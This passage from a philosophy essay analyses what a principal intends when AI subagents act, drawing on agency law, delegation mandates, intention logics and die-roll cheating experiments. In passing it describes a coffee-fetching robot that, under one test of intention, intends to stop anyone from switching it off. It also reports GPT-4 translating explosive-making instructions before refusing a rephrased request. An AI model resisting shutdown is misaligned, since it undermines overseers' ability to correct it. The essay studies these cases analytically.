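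However, the rule depends on the agent's reasonable understanding, which may differ from what the principal had in mind. Suppose the manager says "start with the Newcastle accounts", meaning customers in Newcastle, New South Wales, and a clerk in England reasonably takes this to mean Newcastle upon Tyne. The clerk has actual authority to write to the customers in Newcastle upon Tyne, though the manager never intended the clerk to contact them.

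AI agents fit this body of law badly. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes several reasons:

- A legal agent consents to act for the principal. An AI system can't make agreements, own property or lose a licence, so it can neither consent nor pay for its mistakes.
- A human agent usually answers to one principal. The company that trained an AI model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product on it and the user all shape what it does, and the developer's instructions may override the user's.
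- Calling the AI system a subagent in the legal sense doesn't help. A legal subagent is liable to the principal and has to put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it, and an AI system can't reliably do either.

The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the service. In one example, a fictitious literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. The manuscript's author has a legal relationship with LitAI, not with the software.

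These difficulties are mostly about who owes what to whom. The law's reliance on an agent's "reasonable understanding" raises a problem about the principal's intentions, because the credit manager's system spreads the context over several subagents. The third subagent understood its instructions reasonably given the text it had, but a single clerk who had read both the ledger and the charter could not reasonably have understood the job that way. Courts have rules for treating an agent's knowledge as the principal's, but those rules determine who is liable, not what the principal meant.

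### Mandates, tokens and signed purchases

Engineers can't rely on a subagent's consent either, so they record what the principal allows and have software compare proposed actions with the record. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls such a record a *mandate*. It sets out the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints for a system acting on someone's behalf. The principal creates it by an act of authorisation and can revoke it. Even the temperature someone sets on a thermostat is a minimal mandate, so the holder need not accept its role or be an agent in any demanding sense.

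A system has to translate its mandate before it can follow it. "Take care of my travel" might become a standing intention to book trips, a spending limit and a preference for punctuality. Dias Ferreira describes this translation as one of the first places where delegation can fail, because the system may not grasp what the principal meant. The system also has to read later instructions within the mandate. A request for something outside the mandate, however clear, does not widen it unless the principal issues the request as an amendment.

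Authority can shrink along a chain of agents but can't grow. If agent $i$ delegates to agent $j$, Dias Ferreira requires that

$$B_j \subseteq B_{i \to j},$$

where $B_j$ is the set of things that $j$ may do and $B_{i \to j}$ is the set that $i$ has granted. When several parties have set firm limits, only behaviour that all of them allow is permitted.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind apply the same principle to access rights in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). An agent that hands on part of a task should pass on only the access that part needs. They suggest using digital tokens with conditions attached, such as a token that gives read-only access to a single folder. Each agent in the chain could add restrictions before passing a token on. For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further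 down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

Payment systems for AI agents already use records of this kind. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has its own "mandates", cryptographically signed statements of intent that authorise an agent to spend money for someone. A mandate limits how much the principal can lose and provides evidence of who authorised the payment. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers a purchase from finding a product to paying for it, also requires cryptographic proof of authorisation.

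Such a signature proves less than the phrase "statement of intent" suggests. Suppose I sign a mandate for running shoes costing up to $100, and the agent buys a pair made of kangaroo leather. I clearly authorised a purchase on those terms, but nobody can infer from my signature that I intended to buy kangaroo leather, and I might be appalled that the agent did.

### An envelope for the overdue accounts

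The most explicit version of the idea comes from Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*. Before an AI agent acts, they want it to turn a request into four sets of conditions, which they call contracts. These cover what the task means, what evidence the agent may use, what methods it may follow and what it has the authority to do. The *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that meet all four:

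$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a)\}$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions and $\wedge$ means "and". The four Greek letters stand, in order, for the conditions on meaning, evidence, procedure and authority. The agent may carry out an action inside the envelope without asking. It must ask about an action at the boundary, and if an action falls outside the envelope, it must refer the matter to a person or do nothing.

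Armesto and Kolb specify an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. Drafting a letter can therefore be inside the envelope while sending the same letter to a customer is outside it. In their example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone on domestic flights in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, and it may hold a fare but not buy the ticket. They propose the envelope but report no experiments with it.

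The credit manager's envelope might contain these conditions:

- **Meaning:** An account stops being overdue when the customer pays or agrees a date for paying, and not when the firm gives up the debt.
- **Evidence:** The system must use today's ledger, including the notes, and the current customer charter.
- **Procedure:** It must compare every account with the charter before it sends anything.
- **Authority:** It may send written demands for debts of up to £5,000, but not for debts that the customer disputes. It must ask the manager before offering anyone instalments.

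A letter to a customer who owes £300 and has raised no dispute can meet all four conditions. A write-off fails the condition on meaning, and a letter about a disputed debt fails the condition on authority. An offer of instalments is a borderline case, so the system has to ask.

A program that applies this envelope also has to determine how many acts there are, a question Anscombe and Goldman could leave unresolved. If $a$ is the whole mailing, it is outside the envelope because it includes sixty forbidden demands. If each letter is a separate act, the program can send 340 of them.

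Whether the program stops the other sixty depends on what it can find out. For uncertain cases, Armesto and Kolb replace the simple test with a probability:

$$\Pr[\sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a) \mid h, K] \geq \alpha(R(a))$$

The agent may act if the probability that the action meets all four conditions, given the history $h$ and the contracts $K$, reaches a threshold $\alpha$. As the severity $R(a)$ of the action increases, the threshold usually rises and never falls.

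Suppose the threshold for a payment demand is 0.95, and the only uncertainty is whether each debt is disputed. A program that had read the notes would pass 340 letters and stop 60. A program given only the fact that 60 of the 400 debts were disputed would assign each letter a probability of 0.85 and stop them all. A program that had the list and the letter, but no sign of any dispute, might assign a probability of 0.99 and pass all 400.

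Narrowing the third subagent's permissions would not necessarily help. Its token might allow it to send this letter to the addresses on this list, which is what it does. The token identifies letters by address, but the manager's prohibition depends on whether the debt is in dispute. The subagent's authority stays within the manager's only if somebody has compared the two. Armesto and Kolb recognise a related problem, that an institution may allow each of several steps but forbid the combination. An employee might be allowed to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. They therefore add a condition on the whole sequence of actions. Here, the condition could be that no letter goes out until someone has compared the list with the notes.

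With this envelope, the authorisation view gives plausible answers. On this view, the manager intends the act under the description "sending customers a demand for payment", because the manager authorised written demands in those terms, but not under "breaking the firm's promise", because the manager ruled out demands for disputed debts. The view also accounts for the letters, which were the hard case for the instrument view.

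### Authorised but not intended

Ludwig's own work contains a counterexample to the authorisation view. If I give someone a power of attorney to invest my money as she thinks best, and she sells some of my shares, I count as having sold them because she acted within her authority. But I may have forgotten that I owned them. Ludwig concludes that I am intentionally handling my investments through her but not intentionally making those particular sales. In the same way, a club that leaves hiring to its president hires John Smith and Mary Jones, although the members intended only to hire office staff.

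A defender can narrow the view so that only descriptions in the authorisation carry over to the principal. The power of attorney mentions "handling my investments" but not "selling the brewery shares", so only the first carries over. The narrower view is better, and it fits Garcia-Godinez's distinction between general and specific descriptions.

But people authorise things in words they have never read. Ludwig mentions that someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print. Suppose the manager's mandate is a supplier's standard form, with a clause that permits the system to telephone customers at work. The manager signs without reading it, and a subagent makes such a call. The manager authorised the call under that description but never thought of it. Saying that the manager intended "whatever the form permits" would make far too much count as intended, as "whatever it takes" does.

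The view also fails in the other direction, because principals can intend things that they have no power to authorise. Garcia-Godinez holds that if I order Brian to kill Scott and he does, I have not killed Scott by proxy, since nobody can authorise a murder. A mafia boss may "authorise" a killing within the gang, but this has no force outside it. This seems right as an account of legitimate authority, but the boss obviously intends the killing.

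We could look instead at what the principal *instructed*, whether or not the instruction was legitimate. This handles the boss's case, but it can't distinguish between two managers who sign the same mandate and type the same request. The mandate permits letters and doesn't mention disputes. One manager doesn't know that any customer disputes a debt. The other, the spiteful manager from earlier, makes the request in order to break the firm's promise. "Breaking the firm's promise" carries over only for the spiteful manager, although both managers authorised and instructed the same things. This seems to me decisive against the view that authorisation settles what a principal intends.

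Dias Ferreira's account permits a related gap between what a principal allows and what would serve the principal best. *Agency loss* is the value of the best behaviour the principal has allowed minus the value of what the agent did, with both values judged by the mandate. This loss would always be zero if everything within the agent's authority served the principal equally well.

Authorisation is still good evidence of intention. A manager who writes a sentence permitting letters has thought about letters, and one who rules out write-offs presumably doesn't want any. The evidence gets weaker as the document gets longer and the principal is less likely to have read it. Third parties also need to rely on authorisation rather than intention. A customer who accepts an instalment plan from the system needs to know whether the firm has agreed to it, and can't be expected to investigate what the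 manager had in mind.

### Descriptions that nobody wrote down

Any act has indefinitely many true descriptions, and whoever writes a mandate has to choose a few. A manager who remembers to exclude disputed debts may forget to exclude customers who have just been bereaved, who have asked the firm to write only to their solicitor, or who owe money because of the firm's billing error.

One way to cope is to forbid everything that the mandate does not expressly permit, which is how a delegation envelope works. This deals well with *acts* that nobody foresaw. If the system may only send letters, it can't sell the debts to a collection agency. But it doesn't deal with unforeseen descriptions of a permitted act. The mandate permits sending the letters, and sending the letters *is* breaking the promise, just as sawing the plank was sawing Smith's plank, so breaking the promise is not a separate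 act that the mandate could leave out.

A better defence is to write in general terms. "Do nothing that breaks a promise the firm has made" covers any number of cases in one line. So a short list can cover indefinitely many descriptions, and to that extent the objection fails. But somebody still has to see that the general description applies. The third subagent could have had this rule in its instructions, and followed it as well as it could, while sending all 400 letters. (It is a further question whether such a rule would reach the third subagent at all.)

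Armesto and Kolb accept much of this. They say that turning a request into contracts moves the ambiguity into documents that people can inspect, but doesn't remove it. Some norms are unspoken or contested, and too many conditions can make a system unusable. The system could ask for approval more often, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start to approve them without much thought.

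The law relies on reasonable agents to fill the gaps. This works because human agents know a great deal that nobody has told them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, doubt that it will work with AI agents. Employees learn an organisation's priorities from training, colleagues and conversation, and a manager can ask them whether they understand why something matters. An AI agent has no such history with the organisation, and talking to it may not reliably change how it behaves. Baum and colleagues therefore want principals to spell out their reasons in advance, in a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must turn to a person.

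In one example, the head of a research group has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every message, there would be little point in having the secretary, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would miss things that matter to her. So she writes an agenda, inspects what the secretary has done, and revises the agenda. After an embarrassing week, she might add a rule about discussing unpublished work with journalists.

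This is sensible advice, although the contrast with human employees is slightly exaggerated. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, some of it about debts and disputes, and might well hesitate to chase a disputed debt if it could see the dispute. But it can't know what this firm promised or which sixty customers have complained unless somebody tells it. Revising the agenda also helps only from the second mailing onwards, and Baum and colleagues in effect accept that the first version will have gaps.

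A mandate can also leave out descriptions that the principal does intend. Suppose the manager wants fewer overdue accounts because the bank is about to review the firm's loan and will want to see cash coming in. The mandate doesn't mention the bank, but "trying to bring in cash before the bank's review" describes what the manager wants the system to do at least as well as anything in the mandate. It also explains why the manager ruled out write-offs, and it suggests what the manager would think of a method the mandate doesn't cover, such as a discount for customers who pay this week. To find descriptions like this one, we have to ask what the manager was planning.

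## The view that the principal's plan decides

On the plan view, a principal intends a subagent's act under a description if and only if the act has a place in the principal's plan under that description. A plan consists of the ends someone is pursuing and the steps they have settled on for reaching them. One of the credit manager's ends, for example, is to bring in cash before the bank reviews the firm's loan. A plan need not be written down, and it can include things the principal has no right to order. The view therefore easily handles the mafia boss and the spiteful manager, who are problems for the authorisation view.

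It is less obvious how another agent's action can be a step in my plan, particularly if that agent knows nothing about the plan.

### Acting on someone else's demand

Suppose a smuggler asks a traveller to carry a suitcase through customs, and the traveller doesn't know that there are diamonds in the lining. "Carrying a suitcase for an acquaintance" is a true description of what the traveller is doing, and he would accept it. But a customs officer who knew the whole story could also say that the traveller is carrying the suitcase to get diamonds into the country, even though only the smuggler has that purpose.

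Lusson (2021), in *Vicarious Actions and Social Teleology*, offers an account of descriptions like the officer's. A teleological description tells us what an act is for. Lusson argues that some acts have a "social teleology", which means that what they are for depends partly on the purposes of people other than the agent. They have it because the agent acts *vicariously*, and this requires three things:

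- Somebody else has made a demand.
- The agent acts in response to it.
- The person who made the demand knew that it was likely to succeed.

Some everyday cases show what the conditions exclude. If my neighbour mows his lawn on the morning of my garden party, I may be delighted, but he isn't mowing it for my party, because I didn't ask him to. If I did ask but he never heard me, he still isn't doing it for my party. The conditions also exclude a case where a child on a bridge shouts to a train driver to sound the horn and the driver does, because the child had no good reason to expect a response.

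The child's expectations matter to what the driver's act was for because people build plans from means they can count on. When I make tea by myself, I fill the kettle to boil water, and I boil water to make tea. Each step is for the sake of the next, and I can plan this way because I can count on the kettle. If I can also count on you to boil the water when I ask, then asking you is as good a step as switching on the kettle myself. Your boiling the water becomes one of my means, and its purpose is my tea. The child on the bridge could only hope for the horn, and so couldn't have built a plan around it.

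These conditions suit AI subagents quite well. The executant has to be an agent that responds to demands, so a bat doesn't qualify, but something with the limited intentions of Anscombe's bird might. The executant doesn't have to consent or know what its work is for.

We therefore need to distinguish two sets of descriptions. The first contains the descriptions under which the executant acts intentionally. The traveller intentionally carries a suitcase, but he doesn't intentionally smuggle diamonds. The second contains the descriptions that give the act its point for the person who demanded it. The third subagent may intend to send a letter to the addresses on a list, while for the manager, the point of the letter is to have 100 fewer overdue accounts. The manager intends the act only under the descriptions that belong to the manager's plan. So we can't find out what a principal intended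 by questioning the subagent or looking inside it.

In a long chain, the manager has never addressed most of the subagents. We can still say that the third subagent is responding to the manager's request, since it would have had no instructions otherwise. It is harder to say that the manager expects success. If a task passes through ten agents, each with a 0.95 chance of success, and the failures are independent, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. A good orchestrator will detect failures and try again, so the manager may still have good reason to expect the result. But the manager has no expectation about any particular subagent's act, and may not know that the subagent exists. The manager can only plan on the system doing something that brings the number down.

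### The driver and the navigator

Roth (2017), in *Entitlement to Reasons for Action*, gives a rival account, on which another person's reasons can become reasons for which I act. Suppose I am driving us to a conference downtown while you navigate. You tell me to turn left, and I do. You chose the turn because it leads to Dunedin and then to High Street, but I don't know the route. According to Roth, I am nevertheless turning left *in order to take High Street*. Your reason is part of the description under which I act intentionally, unlike the smuggler's purpose in the traveller's case.

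Roth's argument starts with one person acting alone. Suppose I decide to move the sofa to make way for a new fridge, then daydream while I push it. I am still moving it to make way for the fridge. Or suppose I walk down the corridor to collect a printout, forget what I came for, and end up chatting with a colleague. I was still walking down the corridor to collect the printout. So a reason can explain what someone is doing without being in their mind at the time. Roth says that the person is "entitled" to the reason, but he offers no theory of entitlement.

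A reason of this kind also sets the standard for success. If the fridge won't fit past the sofa, I have to push again. In the same way, the navigator's reason sets the standard for the driver's success. If you are navigating and say "left", but I hear "west" and turn right, I have failed at what I was doing, even if I'm not to blame.

Roth thinks that people usually follow instructions with their point in mind, and that the driver's reason is therefore not simply that the navigator said so. If the car seems to be going north, the driver may ask the navigator whether downtown isn't south, but a driver whose only aim was to obey "turn left" would have nothing to ask about. A passenger in the back seat can rely on the two of them without knowing how they choose the route, but the passenger isn't taking part in the navigation.

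My entitlement to your reasons has limits. Suppose you also chose High Street because your ex is sitting outside a café there and you want him to suffer when he sees us. I am not turning left to torment him, because that doesn't serve the end we share. Roth is less sure about a case where you are going downtown for a game and I am going to a museum. Perhaps I am turning left partly to get you to your game, because your plans could affect which part of downtown I drive to. What I know can matter too. My turning left in order to take High Street makes sense if I have merely forgotten that it is closed, but not if I remember and could easily work out that you mean to use it. Roth is inclined to think that I am not entitled to your reason if you tricked me into missing the plan.

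The spiteful manager resembles the navigator with the ex. On Roth's account, the subagents don't send the letters in order to break the firm's promise, because they don't share that end. Lusson's three conditions, however, allow breaking the promise to be the point of sending them. The two accounts differ on how to explain the *subagent's* act, but they give us no reason to disagree about the principal, since the manager clearly wanted the promise broken, just as the navigator wanted the ex to suffer. Our question is about the principal, so we can leave this dispute open.

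Roth's account still helps with Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions. In the case of the overdue accounts, no one party could answer them all. The driver can't either, and has to ask the navigator why they are turning left. If Roth is right, the parties' answers can still form a single explanation of a single act. That leaves open whether a subagent looks through its instructions as the driver does or only complies with them.

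Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, develops Roth's idea. In one example, a colleague phones and asks me to find a document in our office. She sends me to the filing cabinet, then to the bookshelf, and then to her desk, where I find it. Story argues that a directive communicates an intention, which the other person usually adopts without deliberating about it. My search therefore expresses my colleague's agency as well as mine. This is plausible for the third subagent, which received exact instructions from the orchestrator. But the manager communicated only the intention that the number of overdue accounts should fall by 100, and the orchestrator had to work out how.

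### By some means or other

If I ask a friend to get me home from the airport, I intend her to get me home by some means or other. She might drive me herself or send a taxi. If she sends a taxi, that fulfils my intention, but I didn't intend her to send one, because I had left the means open.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, developed a logic of intention for artificial agents that allows for this. The logic starts with the *persistent goal*, as Creel (2005) explains in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. An agent has a persistent goal that $p$ if it believes that $p$ is false now, has the goal that $p$ be true later, and won't drop this goal until it believes that $p$ is true or never will be. An agent intends to bring about $p$ if it has a persistent goal of having brought about $p$ by some course of action $e$. Just before doing $e$, it must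 believe that *something* it is about to do will bring about $p$, and its goals must not rule out $e$ as the way this happens.

So the agent doesn't need to have a particular course of action in mind. If $P$ stands for "the agent has the persistent goal that" and $B(e, p)$ for "$e$ brings about $p$", then

$$P\big(\exists e\; B(e,p)\big) \quad \text{does not imply} \quad \exists e\; P\big(B(e,p)\big).$$

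An agent can be committed to there being some course of action that brings about $p$ without being committed to a particular one. Similarly, an agent with a persistent goal that "$p$ or $q$" need not have a persistent goal that $p$ or a persistent goal that $q$. For example, a manager who wants either letters or telephone calls to bring in the money need not be committed to letters or to calls.

Cohen and Levesque's definition concerns what the agent itself does, so to apply it to delegation we have to let $e$ include what others do at the agent's request. The definition then does better than "whatever it takes", which implied that the manager intended a write-off. The manager doesn't want the firm to lower the number by giving up debts, so the manager's goals rule out a write-off. If the system wrote off 100 debts, it would hit the target without fulfilling the manager's intention. Hitting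 the target by sending letters would fulfil it, because the manager has nothing against letters.

A means can fulfil an intention without being part of it. To see whether a means is part of the principal's plan, we can ask what the principal would have to reconsider if it changed. Suppose the orchestrator had decided to telephone the customers instead of sending letters. A manager who had only asked for 100 fewer overdue accounts would not have had to rethink anything. But a manager who had chosen letters because calls annoy customers would have had to step in or make a new plan on learning of the change. So when the orchestrator sends letters, only the manager who chose them intends the act as "sending customers a demand for payment", while both managers intend it as "trying to cut the number of overdue accounts by 100".

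A plan can also fill up as it goes along. If the orchestrator reports that it has chosen letters and the manager says "fine", the manager's plan now includes letters. (Experiments on vague instructions bear on how much a request like this leaves open in practice.)

### Pain at the dentist's

Plans also have effects that the planner expects but doesn't want. In their teaching slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues give the example of someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt. It doesn't follow that this person intends to be in pain. The *side-effect problem* is how to define intention so that an agent doesn't count as intending every result they expect.

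In Cohen and Levesque's logic, if an agent has the ordinary goal that $p$ and believes that $p$ implies $q$, then it also has the goal that $q$. A patient whose goal is to have a tooth filled, and who believes that this means pain, therefore has pain as a goal. But pain need not be a *persistent* goal. If the patient learns of a painless treatment, he drops the goal of pain, although he hasn't had the pain and doesn't think it has become impossible. He keeps the goal of having the tooth filled.

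Creel reports that Cohen and Levesque admitted their solution was imperfect, and the dentist example shows where it can fail. Suppose nobody tells the patient about the painless treatment, and he expects pain until the drill starts and he feels it. He never drops the goal of pain before achieving it, so by the definition it is a persistent goal. Yet he wants the pain no more than the patient who heard about the alternative. We need to test whether he *would* have dropped the goal if he had known, which means considering cases that don't occur.

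### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for which outcomes an agent intends. In its simplest form, an agent who does $a$ intends to cause an outcome $o$ if some other action $a'$ would be just as good for the agent once $a'$ was also guaranteed to cause $o$.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If we guaranteed that Bob would get the money anyway, he would no longer want to burn down the garage, so he intends to collect the money. If we guaranteed that Alice's car would be destroyed anyway, he would still want to burn down the garage, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

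Under this test, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it finishes, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were certain anyway.

Sometimes an agent needs several reasons to act. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but she would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. So Ward and colleagues also count $o$ as intended if it belongs to a *set* of outcomes that passes the test and no smaller set of them would pass on its own. The charity's newsletter, which Alice will also receive, isn't in the set because the three outcomes are enough without it.

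The full definition applies to policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Its central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi} \mid \mathbf{W}}\Big].$$

The left side is the expected utility of the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows. The right side is the expected utility of an alternative policy $\tilde{\pi}$ if the outcomes $\mathbf{Y}$ turned out as they would have under $\pi$, in the circumstances $\mathbf{W}$. The set $\mathbf{Y}$ must contain the outcome we are asking about, and neither $\mathbf{Y}$ nor $\mathbf{W}$ may contain anything unnecessary.

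We work out all of this from the agent's own beliefs. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an old example from the philosophy of action. Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when, out of nervousness, he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to run over the pedestrian or to kill his uncle by doing so, because he didn't know they were the same person. Similarly, the man who saws Smith's plank doesn't know that the plank is Smith's.

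### The fifteen payments

The orchestrator expected one customer in four to pay, so the 340 letters about undisputed debts should close 85 accounts and the 60 about disputed debts another 15. The total is exactly the target of 100, so the system can't reach it by letter without the disputed debts.

Suppose instead that one subagent does the whole job. It has read both the ledger and the charter, has done this sum, and aims only to close at least 100 accounts. Is it intentionally demanding payment of the disputed debts, or are those demands like the damage to Alice's car? We can treat the estimates as certain and compare sending 400 letters with sending only the 340.

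| What we guarantee if the subagent sends only 340 letters | Accounts closed | Just as good as sending 400? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | No |
| Fifteen of the sixty customers pay anyway | 100 | Yes |
| All sixty receive a demand from another department, and one in four pays | 100 | Yes |
| The firm breaks its promise to the sixty in some way that brings in no money | 85 | No |

The subagent intends the fifteen payments, and it intends the sixty demands as a means of getting them. If the target had been 80, the 340 letters alone would have been enough, and the test would not count the fifteen payments as intended. So what the subagent intends depends on whether the disputed debts help it reach the target, as well as on whether it knows about the disputes.

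Treating the estimates as certain is a simplification. If each customer independently has a one-in-four chance of paying, 400 letters close at least 100 accounts about 52% of the time, and 340 letters do so about 4% of the time. The subagent still has a strong reason to write to the sixty, but by the full definition it intends their payments only when they make the difference between missing the target and reaching it.

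The last row of the table has the awkward result that the subagent intends to demand payment from the sixty customers but doesn't intend to break the promise, although demanding payment from them *is* breaking the promise. Anscombe would not object to different answers for two descriptions of one act. But the answers differ here only because the table lists the demands and the broken promise as separate outcomes, so that one can be supposed without the other. If the model represented them as a single outcome, the subagent would count as intending both. Ward and colleagues say that an observer's model has to match the agent's own. That is reasonable, but it means that we can't use the test to decide how finely to divide up the descriptions. If the subagent did represent the demands and the promise separately, that would be a poor excuse for breaking the promise.

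The manager compares making the request with not making it. If the number of overdue accounts were certain to fall by 100 anyway, the manager would have no need to ask, so the manager intends the fall. Ward and colleagues prove that, by their definition, agents intentionally cause only what they believe their decision affects. The manager has no belief about disputed debts in this mailing, and so doesn't intend to collect any, even though the target in fact depended on them. The manager does intend that a hundred customers pay, and fifteen of them will have a dispute, just as the pedestrian was Louis's uncle.

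So the informed subagent and the manager want the same number, and the same letters serve both, but only the subagent intends the act under the description "demanding payment of disputed debts."

The test works less well when the manager leaves the method open. Suppose the manager thinks that the system will use either letters or telephone calls, and that either would work. If we guaranteed that the letters would go out anyway, the manager could just as well not make the request. The test therefore implies that the manager intends the letters whenever the system chooses them. This seems too broad, because calls would have suited the manager just as well and required no change of plan. Cohen and Levesque's distinction between being committed to some means and being committed to a particular one gives a better answer.

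The test is also difficult to apply to several agents at once. Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision and leave cases with several decisions to future work. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) defines intention for games with several players, but assumes that all of them know how the game is structured. That assumption fails when a manager doesn't know what is in the ledger. For now, it is safest to apply the test to each party separately, using that party's own beliefs.

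Since it is hard to know what an AI system believes, Ward and colleagues also offer a version of the test that relies on behaviour. We fix an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. In one experiment they discuss, researchers had trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin.

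We could try something similar with the informed subagent by telling it that fifteen of the customers with disputes have already paid. If it then left the rest of the sixty alone, we would have some evidence that it had been seeking those payments. But Ward and colleagues found a complication when they asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. The model translated them, but when the request was repeated with the added information that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4.

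They suggest two explanations. Perhaps GPT-4 didn't identify the text as instructions for C-4 until the user mentioned C-4, and so was in the same position as Louis. Or perhaps it identified them from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. On the first explanation, it didn't intend to teach the user to make C-4; on the second, it may have. Our experiment has the same weakness, because mentioning the disputes might give the subagent the description whose absence we were trying to detect.

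### Does the view reward ignorance?

On the plan view, principals who know less may intend less, so a manager might conclude that it is better not to read the ledger, and better still to use a system too complicated for anyone to follow.

A plan can include staying ignorant. Suppose the manager suspects that many of the debts are in dispute, believes that the firm can't reach the target without collecting some of the disputed ones, and tells the system to keep the notes out of its reports. This manager isn't certain about the disputes, but Davidson's man wasn't certain about his tenth carbon copy either. The manager would gladly leave the customers with disputes alone if they were sure to pay without a demand. So the plan includes both collecting disputed debts and not looking at the notes, and the view doesn't excuse this manager.

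Another manager suspects the same thing but doesn't need the money from the disputed debts and doesn't care whether the system demands it. This manager doesn't intend the demands, which are a side effect, and wouldn't intend them even if certain that the system would make them. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* gives the example of a woman who is sure that her action will cause a death. She doesn't intend the death if her action would still have succeeded had nobody died. The chapter also gives weight to the opposing view that an intention can include side effects the agent regards as morally certain. Jeremy Bentham distinguished "direct" from "oblique" intention, and both philosophers and lawyers sometimes count expected side effects as intended. In that sense, a manager who was certain of the demands intended them obliquely, but the original manager, who had no idea that there were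 any disputes, did not.

For that manager, "not intended" is the right answer. Calling the result intended would put someone who didn't know about the disputes in the same class as someone who used the mailing to break a promise on purpose. The manager may still be to blame for negligence, just as Bob owes Alice a car whether or not he meant to destroy hers.

The objection has some force for AI systems, because they make it easier for a manager to stay ignorant. A human clerk who came across sixty disputes would probably mention them, but in the system with three subagents, the first subagent didn't pass them on because nobody had asked for them. A manager who says "I didn't know" will therefore be telling the truth more often. But once the sixty customers have complained, the manager knows that a mailing like this one can include disputed debts. If the manager then repeats the request, believing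 that the system can't reach 100 without such debts, collecting them is part of the plan.

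## Vague instructions and what the person giving them intends

A credit manager who asks for 100 fewer overdue accounts without saying how may simply trust the system. Another may type the same request with a fair idea of what the system will do, but prefer not to hear about it. The instrument, authorisation and plan views differ on the second manager, and several recent experiments have put people in roughly that position.

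### Rolling dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a die-roll game that has appeared in hundreds of studies of cheating. Each of 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every pip reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

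One group personally reported the rolls. The others had to let a simple computer program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants gave instructions | The honest choice | Share who made it |
|---|---|---|
| None: they reported the rolls themselves | Report each roll as it fell | 95% |
| Rules: a number to report for each face of the die | The number on the die | About 75% |
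| Examples: one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from | The set in which the reports matched the rolls | About 50% |
| A goal: a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | "Maximize accuracy" | 12–16% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, one group again reported the rolls themselves, while the other 596 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of them delegated, whichever way of giving instructions they were offered, and those who did cheated about as much as the people who had to delegate in the first experiment. The range for the dial covers both experiments and comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary for general readers from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

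Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit hasn't told the program to lie, as they would have by writing the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6". But honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to write out the rules, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness can't explain that drop, because the rules were explicit.

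The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. But they don't seem to have turned it at random. Between a third and a half of those who cheated turned it all the way to "maximize profit", and random turning would have put only a sixth of them there. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the sizes of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

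The only way to earn more than 35 cents in the game is to report some rolls falsely. Turning the dial towards profit means the program will misreport some rolls, though it leaves open which ones and by how much. If the extra money had been certain anyway, participants would have had no use for false reports. So by the test of guaranteeing the outcome, anyone who understood the game and chose profit intended the false reports as a means.

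The credit manager's request is much vaguer. Letters, telephone calls or offers of instalments might all reduce the number without breaking a promise to anyone. To learn about managers like this one, we would need an experiment in which people could reach the goal either honestly or dishonestly and had to guess which the machine would do.

### One setting with two names

Perhaps the people who chose profit had not thought through what the program would do. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested this in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), with 788 people and the same kind of dial. Half of the participants could preview the ten numbers the program would report at each setting. The researchers also changed the labels at the ends of the dial from "accuracy" and "profit" to "honesty" and "cheating" for half of the participants, without changing how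 the program worked.

The preview made no detectable difference to cheating. On a scale from 1 (every report true) to 7 (ten sixes), people chose 4.28 on average with the preview and 4.09 without it. Those who had the preview did look at it. They tried about seven settings before deciding, compared with about three for those without it, and predicted their payoffs more accurately.

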